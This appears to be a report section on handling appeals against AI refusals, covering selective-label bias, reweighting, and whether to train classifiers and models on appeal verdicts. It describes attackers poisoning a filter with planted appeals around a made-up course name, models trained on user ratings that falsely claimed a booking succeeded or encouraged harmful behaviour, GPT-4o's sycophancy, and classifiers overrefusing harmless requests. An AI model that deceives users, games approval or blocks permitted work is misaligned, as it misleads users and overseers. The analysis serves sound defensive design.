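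Gelbach and Marcus (2018), in *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, argue that federal courts can do more than correct single cases and set precedent. Because so many claimants sue, judges can also look beyond the individual case to recurring problems in an agency's work, which the article calls "problem-oriented oversight". Other scholars had concluded that the burdens of court review in these mass programmes outweigh its benefits, but Gelbach and Marcus reply that those scholars considered only error correction and precedent.

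Gelbach and Marcus's argument grew out of several years studying the disability system from the inside. Their work is good evidence of how such oversight can work, but not of how often it succeeds. In one small example from Ho, Marcus and Ray, a Social Security hearing office circulated regular reports summarising court decisions in its field. Many staff members said the reports improved their work, although nobody seems to have measured whether they did.

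An outside body for AI appeals could work in this way too. If it received 40 complaints about blocked virology questions, it would do more good by sending the company one finding about all 40 than by correcting each refusal and leaving the company to notice the pattern. The company would have to reply in writing, either accepting the finding and naming what it would change, or explaining why it thought the reviewer's standard was wrong.

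### Britain's late and thin feedback

In its 2011 report *Right First Time*, the Administrative Justice and Tribunals Council, then an official adviser in Britain, argued that public bodies could save money and spare people distress by making better first decisions. It said they should use appeals to find out what was going wrong.

Feedback from appeals may contain little information. In 2012, British judges often recorded no reason, and the most common reason they gave was convincing spoken evidence from the claimant. An official who reads this learns that the claimant said something persuasive, but not what it was or whether a phone call a year earlier would have brought it out.

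What the department should change depends on whether the official could have asked for the missing fact before the first decision. If so, officials should ask for it sooner. If the evidence didn't yet exist, such as a diagnosis made after that decision, the official did nothing wrong and has nothing to learn from the appeal.

Feedback also arrives late. *The cost of not getting Personal Independence Payment decisions right first time* (Latimer, Shah and colleagues, 2021) puts the average time from claim to appeal decision at 55 weeks, made up of 17 weeks for DWP's first decision, seven for its reconsideration and 31 for the appeal. An official would therefore learn about a mistake some nine months after making it and might have repeated it hundreds of times by then.

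Latimer and colleagues estimated that the 59,407 successful appeals in 2019–20 cost DWP £23 million to £29 million to administer. (Their costs per case imply a low end nearer £21 million.) The estimate leaves out the tribunal's costs, all the decisions that DWP itself changed before a hearing, and the effects on claimants, some of whom lost adapted cars or fell behind on rent while they waited. The report gives only illustrative figures for those wider costs, such as £4.4 million if one successful claimant in 100 needed help with homelessness.

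These figures make a weaker financial case for better first decisions than they seem to. DWP made about 781,000 initial decisions that year, so the administrative cost of successful appeals came to £30 to £37 per decision. If DWP spent £40 more on every claim, it would lose money on administration even if it prevented every successful appeal. Most of the gain would go to claimants, the tribunal and the health service. DWP could do better by spending the money only on claims with little evidence on file, but it needs good records of past appeals to identify them.

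An AI company has the same weak incentive, because the person wrongly refused bears most of the harm. A measure like DWP's 80% figure for upheld decisions can weaken it further. Such a measure also makes the record less complete, because mistakes that reviewers choose not to find go unrecorded. The company should judge reviewers by how often a blind second reviewer agrees with them, and should not set targets for the share of refusals they uphold.

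### What an appeal record must hold

Ho, Marcus and Ray say that any agency's records should at least show who decided the case and who assisted, its procedural history, the issues, the outcome, and what happened later. Records need several more entries because of the failures described above. The table gives these additional entries for the nursing student whose lecture handout set off a biology block.

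| Entry | The nursing student's appeal | What the company can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the system read | Her question and the handout; the cause was page 14 | Whether the question or the file was the problem |
| Layer, version and rule in force | Biology classifier, September version, toxins rule | Whether a later update has already fixed the error |
| Who or what decided each stage, and when | Automated review upheld the block in 40 seconds; a person reversed it in five hours | Who needs the feedback, and how late it is |
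| Facts added on appeal | A link to the textbook; the company could have asked for it | Whether the system misread the request or lacked a fact |
| Standard the reviewer applied | Both the usage policy and the toxins rule allow the question | Whether to fix the classifier or the rule |
| Result for each part of the request | Answered in full | Whether a partial success was really a loss |
| Reasons, as many as apply, and one sentence | "Treated published teaching material as instructions" | What to teach anyone |
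| How the case reached the reviewer | The user appealed | Whether the case can help estimate an overall error rate |
| What happened afterwards | The rule's owner agreed and added an example to the guidance | Whether anyone acted |

The entry on added facts needs three choices: no new facts, a fact the company could have asked for, and a fact that didn't exist at the time of the first decision. The reasons for reversal should include "the first decision was correct when made", or reviewers who reverse a case because of new evidence will have to invent an error. They should also include "none of these", and if reviewers choose that often, the list is missing a reason.

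Reviewers should record their reasons when they decide a case. Ho, Marcus and Ray warn that having other people code the cases afterwards introduces errors and delay. The record should also cover refusals that reviewers uphold, because people who hear only about their mistakes don't learn which of their decisions were sound.

A reviewer with ten minutes per appeal can't answer nearly as many questions as the Appeals Council's 500. Software can fill in the request, the version, the times and the route to review, so the reviewer only has to record the new facts, the standard, the result and the reasons. If that adds a minute to each appeal, 8,100 human reviews a day would need 187 reviewers instead of 170. The company can keep most of these entries after it deletes the conversation if reviewers don't copy private details into the one-sentence reason.

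## Whether to train on appeal outcomes

Suppose a reviewer decides that a biology classifier should not have blocked the nursing student's lecture handout. The company now has a request paired with a verdict, and developers train classifiers on such pairs. Training on every verdict can make the classifier worse in ways that no later appeal would reveal, even though it looks like an easy way to turn complaints into improvements.

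### Five uses for one reversal

The simplest way to use a successful appeal is to correct only that student's case. She gets her answer, and if the reviewer was wrong, the mistake releases only one answer. But the next student with the same handout is still refused, and people who never appeal don't benefit.

The company could also rewrite the rule. If its toxins rule doesn't mention teaching material, a single appeal can expose the gap, because the argument for a better rule doesn't depend on how many people complained. Staff can read a rule, argue about it and change it back, which is much harder to do with what a classifier has learned. But rules shaped by appeals may suit the kinds of people who appeal, and an exception for published teaching material also shows attackers what to imitate.

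Adding the student's request to the classifier's training data would go further. Successful appeals supply real examples of requests the classifier wrongly blocks, in words that staff inventing examples might never think of. But people who appeal aren't typical users, their successful appeals all push the classifier towards blocking less, and anyone can file an appeal to influence the classifier.

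A company could also reward or penalise the main model according to appeal results. This would affect the refusals that the model writes itself, which a new classifier would leave unchanged. In Jordan's tests, these refusals far outnumbered blocks on several models. But a general-purpose model may learn the wrong lesson, such as pleasing whoever complains, and apply it to unrelated subjects.

The company could instead keep the case out of training and use it to test every new version of the classifier. The test would catch an old mistake if it came back, and it can't loosen the filter by itself. But a test set built from appeals covers only mistakes that people appealed. And if engineers keep adjusting the classifier until it passes, they are in effect training on the test.

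### Verdicts that exist only because someone appealed

Appeal verdicts are selective labels, meaning that an earlier choice determines which cases have a known correct answer. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty using bail decisions. Researchers can see whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge releases them. An algorithm trained on released defendants therefore learns about people whom judges already thought safe.

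Their method for testing such an algorithm, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and let the algorithm choose the ten riskiest to jail. They then compare the outcomes of the remaining 80 with those of the 80 the strict judge released. If both judges see similar defendants, the comparison is fair, and nobody has to guess what the jailed defendants would have done.

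Appeals have no equivalent of the lenient judge, because even the users most willing to appeal leave most of their refusals unreviewed. But the underlying problem is the same. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the system people want to improve.

Lenders have worked on this problem for decades. A lender sees whether accepted applicants repay but never learns whether rejected applicants would have. Reject inference means guessing those missing outcomes so that a credit model can learn from them. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) tests it on unusually good data, because Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of those borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of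 those Monedo had accepted in the normal way.

When comparing one good and one bad borrower from the random group, a model trained only on accepted applicants gave the bad one the higher risk score about 80% of the time. Treating every rejected applicant as a bad risk reduced this to 67%. The best method, which inferred outcomes for a small, carefully chosen set of rejected applicants, reached only 82%. Inferring more outcomes added noise and made the models less accurate.

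An AI company would repeat the lender's worst mistake if it trained on all its refusals and marked each as correct unless an appeal had reversed it. In the earlier example of 1,000 refusals, 100 were wrong and 20 of those led to a successful appeal. The company would train its classifier on the other 80 as if they were correct.

Kozodoi and colleagues found that better testing helped more than better training. In a simulation, a test on previously accepted applicants predicted that about 1% of newly approved loans would go bad, but about 21% did. A company that tests a new classifier only on past appeals could misjudge the classifier's error rate just as badly.

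### Reweighting 29 appeals

The 1,000 refusals produced 29 appeals, 20 from wrongly refused users and nine from rightly refused ones. So 69% of the labels are "wrongly refused", although only 10% of all refusals were wrong. A classifier trained on these labels would learn that most requests like the ones it blocks are harmless.

The standard correction is to weight each case by one divided by its chance of being labelled, which statisticians call the propensity score. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* illustrates this score with patients, whose chance of seeing a doctor depends on their symptoms and their money. In the example, 20% of wrongly refused users appealed, so each of their 20 cases gets a weight of 1/0.20, or 5, and together they count as 100. Only 1% of rightly refused users appealed, so each of their nine cases gets a weight of 1/0.01, or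 100, and together they count as 900. The weighted labels match the full set of refusals.

The trouble is that nobody can calculate the 20% without already knowing how many refusals were wrong. The same 29 appeals fit many different answers:

| Wrong refusals among the 1,000 | Appeal rate of the wrongly refused | Appeal rate of the rightly refused | Weight of each reversed case | Weight of each upheld case |
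|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 40% | 0.9% | 2.5 | 106 |
| 100 | 20% | 1.0% | 5 | 100 |
| 200 | 10% | 1.1% | 10 | 89 |
| 500 | 4% | 1.8% | 25 | 56 |

The company does know that 29 of 1,000 refusals led to an appeal, but this overall rate doesn't help, because using it would give every case the same weight of about 34 and leave the share of "wrongly refused" labels at 69%.

The company can estimate the missing number by auditing a random sample of refusals. If it had a million refusals in the same proportions, checking 3,460 of them would put the share of wrong refusals at roughly 9% to 11%. The weight of a reversed appeal would then be between 4.5 and 5.5, which is precise enough to use.

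That audit would also produce about 346 examples of wrong refusals, in the right proportions, but a few thousand random cases would probably miss rare kinds of mistake. A million refusals would lead to about 20,000 successful appeals, which would include some of these rare mistakes. The company can use the audit to learn how common each kind of error is and the appeals to find varied examples of it.

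Giving every appeal the same weight can correct the total number of wrongly refused users but not the share from each group. Suppose 100 users are wrongly refused: 50 biologists, of whom 18 appeal, and 50 novelists, of whom two appeal. With a weight of 5, the biologists count as 90 people and the novelists as 10. Separate weights of 2.8 for biologists and 25 for novelists correct this, but each novelist's appeal then represents 25 people, so one unusual case can distort what the classifier learns about fiction.

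Weighting appeals cannot correct for the absence of a group that never appeals, such as people who see only a blank reply in another company's study app. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that weighting works only if every kind of case has some chance of being labelled, which is rarely true when people choose which cases get labels.

Weights also fail when the decision to appeal depends on something that isn't in the record. For example, a user's unrecorded reason for asking about a toxin affects both whether the refusal was wrong and whether she appeals, so weights based on topic and account type can't remove the bias. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about decisions that rest on unrecorded information. Without stronger assumptions, its methods can narrow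 the possible results to a range but not to a single answer.

### Why appeals can only loosen a filter

Nobody appeals when a service answers a harmful request, so a company that repeatedly retrains its classifier on successful appeals will keep loosening it.

In the invented service from the start of the report, 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. Suppose the classifier gives each request a risk score, and the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow bell curves of the same width. After each round of appeals, the company raises the blocking threshold enough to halve the number of wrongful blocks. One in five wrongly refused users appeals.

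| Round | Harmless requests blocked | Successful appeals | Harmful requests let through | Wrongful blocks avoided per extra harmful request let through |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 999 | 200 | 5 | |
| 1 | 500 | 100 | 8 | 160 |
| 2 | 250 | 50 | 12 | 61 |
| 3 | 125 | 25 | 17 | 25 |
| 4 | 62 | 12 | 23 | 11 |

A manager who watched only the appeals would see steady progress, with successful appeals down by 94%, but would miss that the number of harmful requests let through had more than quadrupled. The last column shows that the trade-off gets worse with each round. The first round may be worthwhile, since the classifier started out blocking many harmless requests, but the appeals would give the company no reason to stop after it.

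Refusals upheld on appeal don't provide the missing balance, because the classifier already blocks those requests. Training on them can help it keep blocking them but can't show which harmful requests it misses. The company has to get that information elsewhere, for instance from audits of allowed requests, testers who try to get past the safeguards, and the past conversations of accounts banned for confirmed misuse.

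### Reviewers' mistakes and planted appeals

One advantage of appeals is that a reversal is often more reliable than an audit finding. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of wrong refusals and 95% of right ones. The table applies these rates to the 1,000 refusals.

| Where the "wrongly refused" labels come from | Correct labels | Mistaken labels | Share correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| An audit of all 1,000 refusals | 90 | 45 | 67% |
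| The 29 appeals | 18 | Less than 1 | 98% |
| The 29 appeals and 1,000 filed by an attacker's script | 18 | About 50 | 26% |

Most ordinary appellants have a good case, so a reviewer has few chances to reverse a correct refusal. Upheld refusals are less reliable than reversals. The reviewer would wrongly uphold the refusal in two of the 20 good appeals and correctly uphold it in eight or nine of the others, so about a fifth of the "rightly refused" labels would be wrong.

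The last row shows how quickly an attacker could destroy this advantage. Email providers have already dealt with this kind of manipulation. Bursztein, who worked on countering abuse at Google, reported in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that advanced groups of spammers regularly marked huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

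Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples one user can contribute. With a limit of five, the attacker would need 200 accounts to contribute 1,000 appeals. A second independent review of each reversal would also help. If the second reviewer also wrongly reversed 5% of correct refusals, and its errors were independent of the first reviewer's, only two or three of the attacker's 50 false labels would be expected to remain.

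A more patient attacker wouldn't need reviewers to make mistakes. He could file hundreds of appeals over harmless questions that all mention the same made-up veterinary course. Reviewers would correctly reverse these refusals, but the classifier might learn from the reversals that any request mentioning the course is safe. The attacker could then mention the course in a dangerous request. Checking the labels wouldn't catch this, since they would all be correct. The company would have to look for unusual phrases that many appeals share, and test the new classifier on harmful requests with those phrases added.

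Honest reviewers can also agree on the wrong label. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that label bias can't be detected from the data alone and that finding it nearly always requires experts in the field. If an AI reviewer shares the classifier's blind spots, training the classifier on the reviewer's verdicts will make those blind spots worse.

### When the user's approval becomes the reward

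Training the main model on appeal outcomes raises a further problem, because the model talks to the person whose reaction determines its reward. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

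Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway, because it did well on standard tests and users in a small trial liked it. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem, since it measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded. A company would make a similar mistake if it trained a model on appeals and then judged the result by whether the number of appeals fell.

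Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a more extreme case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model told them about the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

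In another setting, simulated users asked for something like therapy, and some rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them and encourage them while treating everyone else normally. Mixing in safety training or using an AI judge to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The simulated users were cruder than real ones, so the experiments show that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it would do so in a real service.

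An appeal verdict is a better reward than a thumbs-up because a reviewer decides it, but the user still decides whether to appeal. If a company penalised a model for every successful appeal, the model could reduce its penalties by refusing fewer harmless requests. It could also prevent appeals by giving a vague, useless answer instead of openly refusing, or by persuading the user that her question was improper. Scoring the model on randomly chosen conversations, whether or not the user complained, would remove the incentive to prevent appeals.

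Training on appeal verdicts can have side effects even when the verdicts are correct. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three small open models to refuse harmful requests. The two larger ones learned to refuse more than 90% of them, but refusals of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process, also rose above 20%. The models treated the two kinds of prompt as similar, so training them to refuse one also increased refusals of the other.

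The effect probably works in the other direction too, so rewarding a model for answering alarming but harmless questions may make it answer harmful ones more often. Lu and colleagues found that it helped to train the models to tell the two kinds of prompt apart before teaching them to refuse. A company could apply the same idea by pairing each refusal reversed on appeal with a similar request that the model should still refuse.

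### Why an AI company can't copy the lender's experiment

Monedo lent to some rejected applicants at random and learned whether they repaid. An AI company could similarly answer a random share of the requests it would normally refuse. This is a bad idea for requests about weapons.

Monedo would have lost less than $740,000 even if none of the 1,967 borrowers had repaid anything, assuming an average loan of $375, as Kozodoi and colleagues do in their profit estimates. One correct answer about growing a dangerous virus could do far more damage.

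The company might also learn little. A missed payment shows up within months, but someone who receives instructions for making a toxin may do nothing visible for years, or may act without anyone tracing the attack back to the answer. Attackers could also exploit the experiment. If the company randomly released one refused request in 500, someone who sent the same request 500 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Random release makes more sense for subjects where a wrong answer does little harm, such as crude jokes or violent fiction.

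Experts can label requests on dangerous subjects without anyone answering them. As in the audit, the experts should not know what the classifier did or whether anyone appealed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* supports using experts' judgments to fill in missing outcomes when they consistently agree. Where they disagree, the company's rule may be unclear, and training on either answer would hide that.

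The wording of the experts' task matters too. *Judging facts, judging norms* warns against assuming that labels about facts can teach a model to judge whether someone broke a rule. The classifier has to learn the question "Do our rules allow an answer?", not the factual question "Does this text describe how a toxin works?" For the student's handout, the answer to both is yes.

Like audit verdicts, experts' labels show only whether a request fits the rules, not whether the rules themselves are too strict or too loose.

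### How Anthropic revised its biology classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier behind Fable 5's biology safeguards to make fewer false refusals. Anthropic had launched the model with a very broad policy, knowing it would frustrate people with legitimate questions, because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

Meanwhile, users complained. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026) reports that harmless requests were triggering the safeguards and some sessions stopped mid-task. The blocking had become a running joke, and one observer said that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

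Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed content from content the safeguards should catch. The new version described harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then created new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and on research that could serve either medicine or weapons. The update reached Anthropic's own products on August 6 and was due to reach other companies' cloud services later.

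In the company's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Most of the improvement was for everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and doctors could also get more help with clinical tasks. Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model. Anthropic also kept a safety margin, so the classifier still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. The updated classifier could either allow or block the nursing student's question, because it is both educational and about a toxin.

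In September, Anthropic described the result more narrowly, as 85% fewer interventions on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If a fifth of the original fallbacks had been research questions that still fall back today, an 85% drop in the rest would have cut the total by only 68%. Both descriptions can be accurate if nearly all the original fallbacks were on elementary questions, which is plausible given how much the first version blocked.

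Neither description shows how many more harmful requests get through. A company can reduce wrongful blocks by raising the threshold, which lets more harmful requests through, or by making the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which doesn't have to let more through. In the bell-curve example, raising the threshold enough to remove 85% of wrongful blocks would increase the number of harmful requests let through from five to 16. Anthropic reports that the new classifier is better at recognising subtle differences, and rewriting the rules in detail should have that effect. But the main text of its announcement doesn't describe the test set or give the rate of missed harmful requests before or after the update, and "generally" could cover a wide range.

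User reports seem to have played an indirect part. Anthropic tells Fable users that reports of wrongly blocked requests "help us narrow and improve these safeguards", and it describes a similar role for feedback on its page about Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The company doesn't say whether staff read the reports to find faults in the rules, test new versions on them or use them as training examples. In explaining how it made the August revision, it mentions feedback only from experts. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it trains on the reports from its coding tool.

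If the reports were used only to find weak spots in the rules, that was probably the right use for them. Training examples written from rules don't over-represent the people who complain most, and an attacker can't add to them by filing reports. But they miss whatever the rule writers overlooked, so real cases are still valuable for testing. Mistakes in such a classifier can also spread to other models, since Opus 5.5 now has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's.

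### From an appeal to a new classifier

A safer process would answer the nursing student at once but keep her appeal out of training for a while, perhaps a month. During that time, the company can look for accounts filing similar appeals and discard cases from accounts it bans for abuse. It should limit each user to a few examples and get permission before training on anyone's conversation. If the student says no, staff can still write a new example that includes a textbook passage about a toxin, without copying anything from her conversation.

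Next, two experts who don't know about the appeal relabel the request, judging only its text. The request arrives mixed with audit cases and allowed requests. Suppose a reviewer reversed a pharmacist's block because she proved her profession. Her words alone shouldn't become an example of a safe request, since the same words from someone whose profession is unverified may deserve a block. The company should either leave her case out of the training data or give the classifier her verified profession as input. If the experts find that the rule caused the mistake, the company should rewrite the rule before creating any training data.

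The company then uses the latest audit to reweight the remaining cases separately for each topic and type of user. It caps very large weights so that no single appeal dominates. It also adds harmful requests that resemble those whose refusals were reversed, including some disguised as course handouts.

Before release, the new classifier has to pass two tests, one on harmless requests and one on harmful requests, none of them used in training. The harmless requests should come mainly from the audit, with past appeals such as the student's scored separately. The harmful requests should come from expert testers and confirmed misuse, and there have to be enough of them to show a real decline in detection. If the old classifier misses 5% of harmful requests, testing each version on a separate set of 200 could easily fail to detect a rise to 9%, while sets of 2,000 would usually reveal it. Testing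 both versions on the same requests makes the comparison more precise. The company should set the highest acceptable miss rate in advance, so that it doesn't accept more missed harm in return for a large drop in complaints.

A classifier that passes should first run silently alongside the old one on live traffic, as Bursztein also recommends. Experts can then read a sample of the requests that only the old version blocked, since any new danger will be among those requests. After that, the company can release the new version to a small share of users and keep the old one ready. Reversing a full release can be slow. OpenAI took about 24 hours to fully roll back its flattering GPT-4o update after deciding to withdraw it.

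After the release, the company should monitor random samples of both blocked and allowed requests, because a fall in appeals could mean the classifier has improved or people have given up appealing. It should also run the new version on the blocked requests it still holds, have reviewers check any that the new version would allow, and refund the users whom the old version wrongly refused. If the sample of allowed requests contains more harmful requests than the tests predicted, the company should restore the old classifier before looking for the cause.
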